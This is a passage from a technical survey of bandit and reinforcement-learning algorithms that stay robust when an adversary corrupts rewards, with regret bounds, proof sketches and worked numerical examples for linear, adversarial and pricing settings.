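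The proof above also requires a single best arm, because step 1 leaves out only one arm and step 2 would subtract nothing for a second arm with a gap of zero. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations with several equally good arms, the regret fell as they added copies of the best one, which suggested that the assumption was necessary only for the proof. Ito removed the assumption for Tsallis-INF in another paper in 2021. Jin, Liu and Luo (2023), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*, then removed it for FTRL with a broad family of penalties.

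Learning is easier when rewards vary little. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, designed an FTRL method that predicts each loss and sets its step sizes according to the prediction errors. For an arm whose losses have variance σ², roughly σ²/Δ + 1 replaces 1/Δ in the clean bound. The bound under corruption is of order B + √(CB), where B is the clean bound. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1 for every arm, the main term of B would be about 330 and √(CB) about 580. In exchange, the regret bound for fully adversarial rewards grows by a factor of √(log T).

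Masoudian and Seldin's result applies to any algorithm that satisfies the inequality in step 1. Researchers have also applied the self-bounding method to many other problems, including linear bandits in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026).

### What the epoch-based methods still do better

Tsallis-INF has the better bound on average regret, since its clean part grows as log T rather than BARBAT's log² T, but Hu and Chen argue that BARBAT is more practical. FTRL methods such as Tsallis-INF solve an optimization problem in every round, whereas BARBAT computes its probabilities once per epoch. The difference is small for ordinary bandits, where Newton's method converges quickly, but it matters more when the learner must choose several arms at once. Hu and Chen also consider FTRL hard to adapt to batches and teams, and say that FTRL methods still assume a unique best action beyond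 ordinary bandits.

The epoch-based and elimination methods also give more certainty about a single run. The bounds of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues hold with high probability, whereas Zimmert and Seldin bound only the average regret. Better analysis cannot fully remove this difference, because Auer and Chiang proved that an algorithm with the best possible pseudo-regret on clean data cannot also have the best possible high-probability regret on adversarial rewards.

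### When the rewards are adversarial from the start

In some problems, rewards follow no fixed distribution even before an attacker corrupts them. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, give the example of a program that chooses routes through a network with delays of this kind. An attacker detects which path the program is using and floods that path with dummy packets. In their model, an adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round, and a separate attacker sees each pull and alters the reward of the chosen arm, by at most C in total.

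If this attacker had to act before the learner draws an arm, the altered rewards would be just another adversarial sequence, and the √(KT) bound would already cover regret on them. That argument fails for a strong attacker because an arm's reward depends on whether the learner pulls it. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the learner's altered rewards with the best arm's original ones. This regret differs from the clean regret by at most C.

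A learner that is unaware of the attack can do very badly. Yang and colleagues considered algorithms whose regret is of order √T on every two-armed game without an attack. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order $T^{1/2+2\varepsilon}$ can, with high probability, force regret of order $T^{1-\varepsilon}$ on any such algorithm. For a million rounds and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, a budget of about 4,000 causes a regret of about 500,000. To keep its regret low without an attack, the learner must rarely pull an arm that looks inferior, so the attacker makes the best arm look inferior and uses its budget only when the learner pulls that arm.

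Their algorithm ExpRb resists the attack if it knows C. It chooses arms much as Exp3 does, but also records the lowest probability q at which it has pulled each arm, starting from 1. When it pulls an arm at a probability p below q, it adds a bonus of C(1 − p/q) to the observed reward, then divides by p as usual and lowers the record to p. (It caps the bonus at 1, and then lowers the record by only a fraction 1/C.)

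An attacker does the most damage by waiting until an arm's probability is lowest. If q is the lowest probability so far, spending the whole budget C at q lowers the arm's total estimated reward by C/q. When the probability falls to a new low p, an uncapped bonus adds C(1/p − 1/q) after division by p, which matches the increase in the damage an attacker could do. Together the bonuses add at least C(1/q − 1) to the estimate, nearly canceling the attack. They also inflate the estimates when nobody attacks, but before division they total only about C log T per arm.

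The resulting regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + KC\log T.$$

In a game with ten arms, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the two terms are about 4,800 and 138,000 before constants, while the maximum possible regret is a million. A review published by NeurIPS (2020) gives the paper's lower bound for learners that know C as order √T + C. Wang and colleagues later showed that a strong adversary can force regret of order KC even when the rewards are random, so the factor K in ExpRb's bound is unavoidable.

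## What changes when rewards depend on features and the adversary sees the chosen action?

Regret of order KC is too large for a platform with 100,000 ads, since a corruption budget of only 10 could cause a regret of about a million. But similar ads tend to earn similar rewards, so a click on one travel ad gives information about the others. Linear bandits use this similarity by describing each arm with a list x of d numbers, its features. The arm's mean reward is ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of each feature times its weight, where the d weights θ are unknown. The learner therefore has to estimate d weights instead of K separate means.

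In a linear contextual bandit, the available arms also change from round to round, for example because the features describe how well each ad suits the current visitor. Regret compares the learner with the best arm available in each round. Features have length at most 1 and mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret is at most 2 per round. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary is strong and regret is calculated from clean rewards.

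### Optimistic least squares

The standard algorithm, OFUL, fits the weights to past rewards by least squares, with a small penalty that keeps them from growing too large. It also records how much data it has in each direction of the feature space:

$$V_t = I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} x_s r_s, \qquad u_t(x) = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}.$$

u_t(x) is the learner's uncertainty about arm x. If every arm has its own feature, an arm with n pulls has uncertainty 1/√(1+n), much like the width of an ordinary confidence interval. OFUL pulls the arm with the highest score $\langle\hat\theta_t, x\rangle + \beta u_t(x)$, so greater uncertainty raises an arm's score. On clean data, a radius β of order √d is large enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

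If every arm's true mean is within βu_t(x) of its estimate, the chosen arm is at most 2βu_t(x_t) worse than the best one. The squared uncertainties of the chosen arms add up to at most order d over T rounds, because each pull reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. The uncertainties then add up to at most order √(dT), and multiplying by β, which is of order √d, gives a regret of order d√T. For d = 10 and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000.

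### Why rarely explored directions are vulnerable

Suppose the learner has pulled an arm with only the first feature 9,999 times and an arm with only the second feature 3 times. One unit of corruption shifts the estimated weight of the first feature by 1/10,000 and that of the second by 1/4. The shift is 2,500 times as large for the second feature, but the learner's uncertainty is only 50 times as large, so the corruption does 50 times as much harm there relative to that uncertainty.

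A false reward with an error of c on arm x shifts the estimate by |c|u_t(x), measured in the same units as β. For a direction the learner has never explored, u_t(x) can be 1. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, explain that a learner that allows for this worst case must enlarge β by order C. Since β multiplies the sum of all uncertainties, the regret bound gains a term of order C√(dT). With C = 1,000 in the example, this term is about 3.2 million, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 2 million.

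Most earlier defences eliminate arms, and *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that this does not work when the set of arms keeps changing or is infinite. For a fixed, finite set, Bogunovic and colleagues avoided multiplying the corruption by √T. Their phased elimination algorithm pulls each selected arm a minimum number of times, so that no estimate depends on only a few rewards. Its corruption term is of order d^(3/2)C.

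### Weighting observations by uncertainty

He and colleagues solved the problem for changing sets by giving less weight to the observations that could do the most damage. When the learner pulls arm x_t, it assigns the reward a weight of

$$w_t = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\alpha}{u_t(x_t)}\Big\},$$

where α is a fixed threshold. The learner then uses these weights in the least-squares fit and in V_t, which becomes $I + \sum_s w_s x_s x_s^\top$. It never tries to work out which rewards are false. The bound follows in five steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

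1. A false reward in round s now shifts the estimate by at most |c_s|w_s u_s(x_s), because the uncertainty about an arm can only fall after round s. The weight keeps w_s u_s(x_s) at or below α, so the total shift is at most αC.
2. The radius β must therefore be √d + αC. Choosing α = √d/C makes the two parts equal, and β is still of order √d.
3. In the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most √(dT), as before.
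4. In the other rounds, w_t u_t(x_t) equals α, so u_t(x_t) = w_t u_t(x_t)²/α. The weighted squares add up to order d, so the uncertainties in these rounds add up to d/α, which is √d·C.
5. Multiplying both sums by β gives

$$d\sqrt{T} + dC.$$

In the example, both terms are 10,000. When the gap between the best arm and any other is at least Δ in every round, He et al. also prove a bound of order d²/Δ + dC.

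This protection makes the learner slower to use new information. With d = 10 and C = 1,000, α is about 0.003, so the first reward from an unexplored direction counts for 0.3% of a normal observation. If each arm has its own feature, its rewards reach full weight only after about 200,000 pulls. Until then, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the bonus βu_t(x) is about 4C/n. The weighting extends the extra width of C/n in Lykouris and colleagues' confidence intervals to arms that share features. Like those intervals, it requires knowing C or an upper bound on it.

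*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) adapts the method from linear rewards to general classes of reward functions.

### Ten arms, one prize

Bogunovic and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a corruption term of order dC, even if it is given C. Their example has d arms, each with its own feature. One arm has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, with no noise. The adversary changes the reward to 0 the first C times the learner pulls the good arm.

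Until the learner has pulled the good arm C times, it sees only zeros. With d = 10 and C = 1,000, at most five arms can have had 1,000 pulls after 5,000 rounds. If the good arm is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is at least an even chance that the learner has pulled it fewer than 1,000 times, in which case the regret is more than 4,000.

The example works because the learner finds out about an arm only by pulling it. Bogunovic and colleagues also studied contexts that vary randomly enough that every pull provides information about all the weights. In that case, even a greedy learner, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward, is robust without knowing C. After t rounds it has data proportional to λt in every direction, where λ measures how varied the contexts are, so corruption shifts the estimated weights by at most order C/(λt). Summing over all rounds gives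 a corruption term of order (C log T)/λ.

The factor of 1/λ can be large. It is at least of order 100 if the variation in each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. In the paper's simulations with 25 arms, regret rose roughly in proportion to C for the greedy learner, an optimistic learner and Thompson sampling.

### Why a weak adversary costs only √d

A weak adversary would run out of budget after C rounds of the attack on the ten arms. Liu and colleagues determined how much this limitation reduces regret in linear bandits with a fixed set of arms. The best possible regret is of order d√T + dC, where C is the total change to the rewards of the pulled arms, and d√T + √d·C∞, where C∞ is the sum of the largest change in each round.

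Their algorithm works in epochs of doubling length. Throughout an epoch of m rounds, it draws arms at random from a fixed distribution p, estimates θ from the results, and drops the arms that trail by too much. The estimated reward of arm b changes by

$$\frac{1}{m}\, b^\top G^{-1} a, \qquad G = \sum_{a} p(a)\, a a^\top,$$

for each unit of corruption in a reward from arm a. The learner chooses p so that $b^\top G^{-1} b$ is at most d for every remaining arm, which is always possible. It follows that no single unit of corruption shifts an estimate by more than d/m. Averaged over the random draw, however, the square of the shift is at most d/m², so the average size of the shift is at most √d/m. A strong adversary can wait for the draws with the most influence, whereas a weak one gets only the average.

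For example, suppose the arms are the 1,024 vectors whose ten features are each +1/√10 or −1/√10, and the learner draws each with equal probability. The influence of arm a on the estimate for arm b is the number of features on which they agree minus the number on which they differ, divided by m. A weak adversary can raise the rewards of arms that mostly agree with b and lower those of arms that mostly differ, so that every unit of budget shifts the estimate in the same direction, by about 2.5/m on average. A strong adversary can use its budget only when the learner draws b or the arm that differs from b on every feature, which shifts the estimate by 10/m per unit.

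Let Z be either dC or √d·C∞. Apart from sampling error, an arm that survives an epoch is worse than the best arm by at most order Z/m. The next epoch has 2m rounds, so such arms add regret of order Z per epoch, over only about log T epochs. In the running example, Z is 10,000 if C is 1,000 and about 3,160 if C∞ is 1,000.

To get the smaller corruption term, the learner must draw a fresh random arm in every round. The phased elimination of Bogunovic and colleagues and the weighting method of He and colleagues can run without randomness, in which case a weak adversary does as much damage as a strong one. Liu and colleagues left open whether the corruption term can be of order √d·C∞ instead of d·C∞ when the set of arms changes every round.

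### A wrong model as a form of corruption

Rewards are rarely an exactly linear function of the features. Fitting a linear rule anyway is equivalent to learning from rewards that an adversary has altered by the size of the misfit. If the misfit is 0.001 in each of a million rounds, the total corruption C is 1,000, and the bound of He and colleagues gives a corruption term of 10,000. Algorithms designed for a constant misfit reduce this term to about 3,160, again smaller by a factor of √d.

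The misfit does less harm if it is confined to bad arms. Liu and colleagues consider a misfit of at most ρ times an arm's gap, as when a company has modelled its best products carefully and the rest roughly. The total corruption is then at most ρ times the regret R itself, so a bound for strong adversaries becomes

$$R \le d\sqrt{T} + d\rho R.$$

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), the last term is at most R/2, so another self-bounding argument shows that the regret is at most 2d√T. A specialized algorithm by Liu and colleagues achieves the same rate for ρ up to order 1/√d. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to T when ρ exceeds this level by more than a logarithmic factor.

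### When the weights themselves are adversarial

In adversarial linear bandits, an adversary also chooses a new θ_t in every round, and the learner competes with the best fixed arm. As in the adversarial bandits of Yang and colleagues, a strong adversary's corruption is a separate problem from the changing θ_t, because it depends on the arm the learner has drawn.

Liu and colleagues obtained the first bounds for this problem. Against a weak adversary, they matched the rate for fixed weights, d√T + √d·C∞. Against a strong adversary, their bound was √(d³T) + dC, which is √d times the uncorrupted rate even when C is zero.

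The difficulty lies in estimating rewards when the weights change every round. The usual estimate for arm i, after the learner draws arm j and sees the reward y, is

$$x_i^\top G^{-1} x_j\, y, \qquad G = \sum_l p_l\, x_l x_l^\top,$$

where p_l is the current probability of arm l. For a single arm with its own feature, this reduces to dividing by the probability, which lets a strong adversary multiply its corruption by 1/p. When arms share features, the damage also spreads. The multiplier for arm i is at most the square root of $x_i^\top G^{-1} x_i$ times the square root of $x_j^\top G^{-1} x_j$. If the first of these quantities is 4 and the second is 10,000, one false reward from the rare arm j can shift the estimate of the well-explored arm i by up to 200.

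Liu and colleagues kept the multiplier small by sampling from a concentrated distribution over a space with about d² dimensions instead of d. The extra dimensions cause the additional √d.

Di and Gu removed it by giving each arm a radius r_i that limits how far a false reward can shift its estimate. They multiply the observed reward by

$$\frac{x_i^\top G^{-1} x_j}{r_j}, \qquad \text{now with } G = \sum_l \frac{p_l}{r_l}\, x_l x_l^\top.$$

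Because the radii appear in both places, the estimate is still correct on average when there is no corruption. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses the radii so that $x_l^\top G^{-1} x_l$ is at most r_l² for every arm l.
2. The multiplier is then at most r_i r_j/r_j, which is r_i. It no longer matters which arm the learner drew.
3. The learner never lets a radius shrink, so over the whole game corruption shifts the total estimate for arm i by at most C times its final radius. (A further adjustment to the estimates triples this limit.)
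4. The learner uses FTRL with a bonus for each arm proportional to C times its radius, which cancels the shift.
5. The bonuses add to the regret only as the radii grow. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, this growth adds up to order d log T, so the bonuses cost order dC apart from logarithms.

If every arm has its own feature, the radius is roughly 1 divided by the arm's lowest probability so far. The bonus then works much like the one in ExpRb, which raises an arm's estimate when the arm's probability reaches a new low.

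For K arms, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, apart from logarithmic factors. If the set of arms is infinite, the learner can replace it with a fine grid, which gives d√T + dC. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the leading term falls from about 31,600 to 10,000. Worst-case regret is therefore no higher with adversarial weights than with fixed ones, under either kind of corruption.

The version for general sets of arms is not computationally efficient, because its grid grows exponentially with d and could need about 10⁶³ points in this example. The earlier algorithm of Liu and colleagues is probably not efficient either. Their efficient alternative has a regret bound of d³√T + d^(5/2)C, or about 1.3 million with C = 1,000. The constants in Di and Gu's bound are also large. With 1,000 arms, C = 1,000 and a failure probability of 5%, their theorem limits the regret to about 3 million,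 which is more than the maximum possible regret of 2 million.

### A cheap way to learn does not make corruption cheap

On clean data with fixed weights, playing one arm can provide a lot of information about others. Suppose two ads are almost equally good, and a third, poor ad has features that make its rewards a clear indication of which of the two is better. Showing the poor ad a few times may add less regret than comparing the good ones directly. The lowest regret at which a learner can gather enough information is c* log T, where c* depends on the arms and the weights and can be far smaller than 1/Δ.

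*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* gives the first method based purely on FTRL whose regret is of order c* log T on clean data, up to a factor of log K, and √(dT log K) for fully adversarial losses. It also raises the question of whether the regret added by corruption can depend on c* instead of the gap. Corruption changes the weight vector, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest resulting change to any arm's loss. Because the learner incurs the corrupted losses, the added regret can scale with √C, as it did for experts and ordinary bandits.

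The answer is no. The paper constructs problems in which c* stays constant while the gap Δ becomes arbitrarily small, and proves that, for large enough C and T, some corruption forces every algorithm to incur a regret of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{C/\Delta}\big\}.$$

For C = 1,000, Δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this is about 316, whereas √(c*C) would be about 32 if c* were 1. The algorithm nearly matches the lower bound. Its corruption term is of order √(Cd log K) divided by Δ^(129/256), and the 1/256 by which the exponent exceeds one half increases the term by only about 2% when Δ is 0.01.

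With infinitely many arms, even a square-root dependence on C may be impossible. It is achievable, up to a logarithmic factor, if each arm's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best arm. This condition fails on a disc, because the gap near the best point shrinks with the square of the distance. The paper describes a fixed set of arms in the plane that violates the condition, where every algorithm has regret of at least order C^(2/3) when C is about √T.

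### Clicks and heavy tails

A click probability must stay between 0 and 1, so a linear rule fits it poorly. Generalized linear bandits pass ⟨θ, x⟩ through a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped logistic function. Where the curve is almost flat, a large change in θ hardly affects the rewards, so each reward gives little information about θ.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* adapts the weighting of He and colleagues by measuring uncertainty with the local slope of the curve. It also handles rewards of different precision. A click rate averaged over 1,000 page views varies less by chance than a single click, so a learner would normally give it more weight, but the adversary can still corrupt it. The algorithm therefore increases an observation's weight with its precision only up to α divided by the uncertainty.

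The corruption term is of order dκC, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope that the assumptions allow. If click probabilities can be as low as 1%, the smallest logistic slope is about 0.01 and κ is about 100. For d = 10 and C = 1,000, the corruption term is about a million. The paper's lower bound is dC, or 10,000, which leaves a gap of a factor of κ. The main term depends on the slope at the best arm instead of the smallest slope. If the best ad has a click probability of 10%, the main term is about 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the linear bound.

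Some rewards, such as financial returns, occasionally take extreme values without any attack. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise with infinite variance, as long as its absolute value raised to the power 1 + ε has a finite average for some ε between 0 and 1. The algorithm measures errors with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme reward has limited influence. It also scales errors down when the arm's estimated reward is uncertain or the corruption budget is large, which has much the same effect as He and colleagues' weights. An earlier method that handled both heavy tails and corruption required finite variance and refitted all past data in every round, whereas this algorithm's computation per round does not grow over time.

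With constant noise levels and a known budget of at least 1, the regret is of order

$$d\,T^{\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}} + d\,T^{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2(1+\varepsilon)}}\,C.$$

For ε = 1, the bound is the familiar d√T + dC. For ε = 1/2, each unit of corruption adds T^(1/6) times as much to the bound. Over a million rounds, that is a factor of 10, and with d = 10 and C = 1,000, both terms rise from 10,000 to 100,000.

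## Must the learner know the budget in advance?

A platform rarely knows in advance how many fake clicks it will receive. BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF work without knowing the corruption budget C, but the uncertainty weighting of He and colleagues takes C as an input. Whether a learner can do without knowing C depends mainly on the adversary. Against a weak adversary, the learner can choose at random which observations to rely on, so the adversary must corrupt many rounds to reach those few. Not knowing C then usually increases regret by no more than logarithmic factors. A strong adversary sees the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback, and in that case not knowing C changes how fast regret grows with C.

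### Running a copy for every guess

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a general method, COBE, that does not need to know C when the adversary is weak. COBE runs several copies of an algorithm that needs an upper limit on C, each with a different guess for that limit. Suppose the algorithm's regret is of order d√T + dC when its limit is correct. With a million rounds, the guesses are 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, up to about a million. Guesses below √T = 1,000 would not improve the bound, because d√T would already be the larger term.

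In each round COBE picks one copy at random, and only that copy acts and learns. The copy with the lowest guess gets about half of the rounds, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. This random choice reduces the corruption each copy encounters, as it does for the layers of Lykouris and colleagues. If the true budget is 4,000 and the copy that guesses 4,096 gets about an eighth of the rounds, that copy encounters only about 500 units of corruption, so it needs protection against about 512 units, not 4,096. Because a copy's share of the rounds halves whenever the guess doubles, every copy needs the same protection, and copies with high guesses add no more regret than copies with low ones.

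The copy that guesses 1,024 is in trouble, because it meets about 2,000 units with protection against 512. COBE detects such failures by comparing the copies' results:

1. Divide each copy's total reward by its share of the rounds. This estimates what the copy would have earned by playing all the time.
2. Compare every pair of copies. Check whether the one with the lower guess trails the other by more than its own regret bound and chance can explain.
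3. If so, drop the copy with the lowest guess and start again with the rest. The next guess now gets half of the rounds.

While the corruption is below the lowest guess, every copy's guess is high enough and all of them do nearly as well as the best arm, so with high probability the test raises no alarm. Once the corruption exceeds the lowest guess, a copy with a high enough guess still does nearly as well as the best arm, and the test prevents the others from falling far behind it. A copy whose guess is too low can therefore keep running only while the error does little harm. There are at most about ten restarts in the example, so the total regret is of the same order as for a learner that knows C, up to logarithmic factors.

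For linear bandits whose arms change from round to round, Wei and colleagues obtained a bound of order

$$d^{4.5}\sqrt{T} + d^4 C_\infty,$$

where C∞ is again the sum of each round's largest change. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the first term is about 32 million, far above the maximum possible regret, and the underlying algorithm is computationally infeasible. Their efficient alternative replaces C∞ with $\sqrt{T\sum_t c_t^2}$, where $c_t$ is the corruption in round t. If the adversary spreads 1,000 units evenly over a million rounds, this is still 1,000. If it corrupts 1,000 rounds completely, it is about 31,600.

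Both weaknesses come from the algorithms that COBE runs copies of, not from COBE itself. He et al. pointed out that when COBE runs copies of their weighting algorithm, its regret is of order d√T + dC∞, the same as when the learner knows C∞.

When the arms are fixed and the best one leads by Δ, selecting among copies normally removes the advantage of a large Δ. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues added a second stage, which plays the most promising arm in most rounds and, with a small probability, runs a robust algorithm on all the other arms. If the promising arm's lead turns out to be too small, the learner returns to the first stage with a higher guess. Ignoring the dependence on d, the resulting bound is of order min{1/Δ, √T} + C∞.

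### Treating changing arms as fixed ones

*Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) improves the dependence on d when arm sets are drawn independently from one distribution. The learner chooses a candidate weight vector w, then plays the available arm that scores highest under w. Averaged over the random arm sets, the feature vector of the arm played is a fixed vector g(w). Each candidate therefore behaves like a fixed arm, so an algorithm for fixed arms can choose among the candidates.

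With unknown C∞, this gives a regret bound of d√T + d^(3/2)C∞. For d = 10 and C∞ = 1,000, the corruption term is about 31,600, down from 10 million. COBE with He and colleagues' weighting has a smaller term, 10,000, and doesn't need random arm sets. The reduction is attractive because, as Hanna and colleagues note, any better algorithm for fixed arms also improves the result for random ones. The corruption term of √d·C∞ that Liu and colleagues later proved for fixed arms should therefore carry over to random arms.

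Arm sets are often not independent from round to round. When a network of sensors tracks a vehicle, the sensors closest to it now will probably be among the closest a moment later. The rewards that led the learner to choose w are then correlated with the arms now available, which biases the estimates. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, solved this by delaying each reward before passing it to the fixed-arm algorithm, so that the arm sets have time to change. The delay is proportional to log T/(1 − β), where β measures how slowly the arm sets change. In their vehicle-tracking data β was about 0.8, which gives a delay of roughly 70 rounds in a million-round game. The bound under corruption stays the same if β is a constant.

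### Why a strong adversary can exploit ignorance

Take any algorithm that does not know C and whose average regret is at most R on every clean game. He and colleagues proved that a strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can raise its average regret to order T. They extended an argument that Bogunovic and colleagues had made for two dimensions:

1. Give each of d arms its own feature. Arm 1 always pays 1/4 and the others always pay 1/8. Each pull of another arm adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R such pulls on average.
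2. At least one of these d − 1 arms gets at most 8R/(d − 1) pulls on average. With probability at least 1/2, it gets no more than twice that number. Call it arm 2.
3. Now let arm 2 pay 3/8, which makes it the best arm. Whenever the learner pulls it, the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8, using 1/4 of a unit.
4. A budget of about 4R/(d − 1) covers all these pulls in at least half of the runs. In those runs the learner sees exactly what it would have seen in the first game. It makes the same choices and loses at least 1/8 in almost every round.

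For d = 10, a million rounds and R = 10,000, an adversary with a budget of about 4,400 can cause regret of about 123,000 in at least half of the runs. A weak adversary would have to lower arm 2's reward in every round, which would take a total budget of 250,000.

A learner that knew the budget could protect itself by pulling each apparently inferior arm about 17,800 times before ruling out that the adversary was hiding a better one. On clean data, these pulls would add about 20,000 to its regret, which is more than the assumed R. The theorem therefore describes a trade-off between low regret on clean data and resistance to attack. The proof uses only the regret in the first game, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 in that game would fail at a budget of about 440.

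The proof also requires an arm that the learner can get information about only by pulling it. No such arm exists under the highly varied contexts that Bogunovic and colleagues studied, so the theorem does not contradict their result for greedy learners.

### Guessing √T

The usual compromise is to run an algorithm designed for known C, using √T as a guess for C. He et al. showed that the regret is then of order d√T if C is at most √T, the same as without corruption. If C is larger, their theorem guarantees nothing better than the maximum possible regret.

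In the example, a guess of 1,000 adds dC = 10,000 to a bound that is already 10,000 before constants. A guess of 10,000 would protect against ten times as much corruption but raise the bound to 110,000, even if nobody attacks. A learner that accepts a clean regret of R can set its guess to R/d, and the impossibility result shows that no algorithm with that clean regret can tolerate corruption of a higher order.

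Guessing a budget of √T does more harm in easy games. If the gap Δ is 0.1 in every round, He and colleagues' bound without corruption, d²/Δ, is only 1,000, and the guess adds 10,000 to it.

### The same limits with ordinary arms

Wang and colleagues derived the corresponding bounds for K separate arms and a strong adversary. The table gives their gap-independent bounds, with values for K = 10, C = 100 and a million rounds. The values omit constants and, where the learner doesn't know C, logarithmic factors.

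| How C enters the bound | Learner knows C | Learner does not know C |
|---|---|---|
| Added | √(KT log T) + KC = 12,800 | √(KT) + KC² = 103,000 |
| Multiplied | √(KT(log T + C)) = 33,700 | √(KC)·T^(2/3) = 316,000, or KC√T = 1,000,000 |

When the learner knows the budget C, it eliminates arms using widened confidence intervals, but stops eliminating after a set number of pulls and plays the remaining arms evenly. When C is unknown, the additive bound comes from dividing the game into phases, each with its own assumed budget. The multiplicative bounds come from model selection over about log₂ T guesses of C, and they limit only the average regret.

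The square of C is unavoidable if the learner is to achieve the best rate on clean data. If its regret is of order √T + C^β, its clean regret is of order √T, so by the impossibility result an attack with C of order √T can cause regret of order T. Then (√T)^β must be at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 2. For a learner with clean regret of order T^(2/3), the requirement weakens to β ≥ 3/2. Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to rule out any bound that adds a power of C to a power of log T. Such bounds do exist against a weak adversary, and Hu and Chen proved one for BARBAT.

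These bounds for unknown C are no better than what the learner gets by running the known-budget algorithm with a fixed guess. With a guess of √(T/K), which is 316 in the example, that algorithm's bound is about 14,900 for any C up to 316, well below the additive bound of 103,000 in the table for C = 100. For any larger C, the fixed guess gives no useful bound, but KC² exceeds a million, so the additive bound is vacuous too. Similarly, a guess of T^(2/3)/K does at least as well as the bound √(KC)·T^(2/3). He et al. made a similar comparison for linear bandits, where the bound of Bogunovic et al. for unknown C also contains C².

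### A price even when the adversary is weak

Not knowing C can also hurt the learner against a weak adversary, if the guarantee must hold with very high probability. Castiglioni and Stradi proved this in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) for a seller who offers a product to one buyer after another and sees only whether each buys. The adversary may falsify the sale report in C rounds. In the simplest version, the highest price a buyer will pay (the valuation) is the same for all buyers and unknown to the seller.

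Their theorem covers every algorithm without knowledge of C, including randomized ones. Even in this simplest version, no such algorithm can keep its regret within

$$O(C) + o(\log^2 T)$$

whatever the budget, if it may fail in at most a fraction 1/T of runs. The second term stands for anything that grows more slowly than log² T. Sellers who know C can achieve order C + log T, so the price of ignorance is at least one extra logarithm, and an existing algorithm shows that it is no more than that.

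The proof compares a clean game in which the valuation is 1/2 with a corrupted one in which it is 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the guarantee is C plus a small multiple of log² T:

1. Prices up to 1/2 lead to a sale in both games, so only a higher price can tell them apart. In the clean game each such test loses a sale worth 1/2. The guarantee therefore limits the seller to a small multiple of log² T tests.
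2. Divide the game into intervals that each end at nine times the round before they start. There are order log T of them, so in at least one, with probability close to 1/2 or more, the seller makes only a small multiple of log T tests. Let s be the number of rounds before that interval.
3. In the corrupted game, the adversary attacks all of the first s rounds and another s rounds chosen at random from the 8s in the interval, so C = 2s. In an attacked round it reports a sale only if the price is at most 1/2.
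4. The adversary doesn't know when the tests will come, but it may be lucky. The probability that all n tests in the interval fall in attacked rounds is at least 18^(−n), which is at least 1/√T when n is a small enough multiple of log T.
5. In that case the seller sees the same reports as in the clean game and keeps its prices at or below 1/2. It loses about 4s in the interval, whereas the guarantee allows 2s plus the log² T term, which is at most s.

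The guarantee fails with probability about 1/(2√T), far more than the permitted 1/T. To avoid this, the seller needs order log T tests in each of order log T intervals, which gives the log² T. The argument does not apply to a seller who knows C, because that seller could tell the game with C = 0 from the game with C = 2s and set different prices despite identical reports.

The attacked rounds in this proof are fixed before the game begins, so hiding the seller's random choices from the adversary does not remove the extra regret. The extra regret may be small, however, because for the guarantee in the sketch, the proof rules out only regret bounds below about 0.005 log² T, which is less than one unit over a million rounds. The proof also depends on the strict failure probability of 1/T. If the seller accepts failure in 1% of runs, a constant number of tests per interval defeats this attack,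 so the proof does not rule out regret of order C + log T.

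## Do the guarantees extend to reinforcement learning, pricing and preference data?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, a decision affects the situations that the learner faces later as well as the current reward. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At each step it observes a state, such as a robot's position, picks one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The probability of each next state, called a transition probability, depends on the current state and action. The learner knows neither these probabilities nor the mean rewards. In what follows, the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1.

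A policy assigns an action to every state at every step, and regret compares the learner with the best policy. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are about 10⁷⁰ policies, too many to treat each one as a separate arm, so the learner has to study individual states and transitions instead.

### Why a false transition does more harm than a false reward

Wei and colleagues measure corruption by its effect on the value of an action. If V(s′) is the reward that the learner can expect from state s′ onwards, the value of action a in state s is

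$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The corruption in an episode is H times the largest change the adversary causes in this formula, over all states, actions and functions V between 0 and 1. The reward at each step is at most 1/H, so a false reward counts for at most 1. A false transition can replace a state of value 1 with one of value 0, which counts as H. In a ten-step episode, one false transition can therefore distort the learner's estimates as much as ten false rewards.

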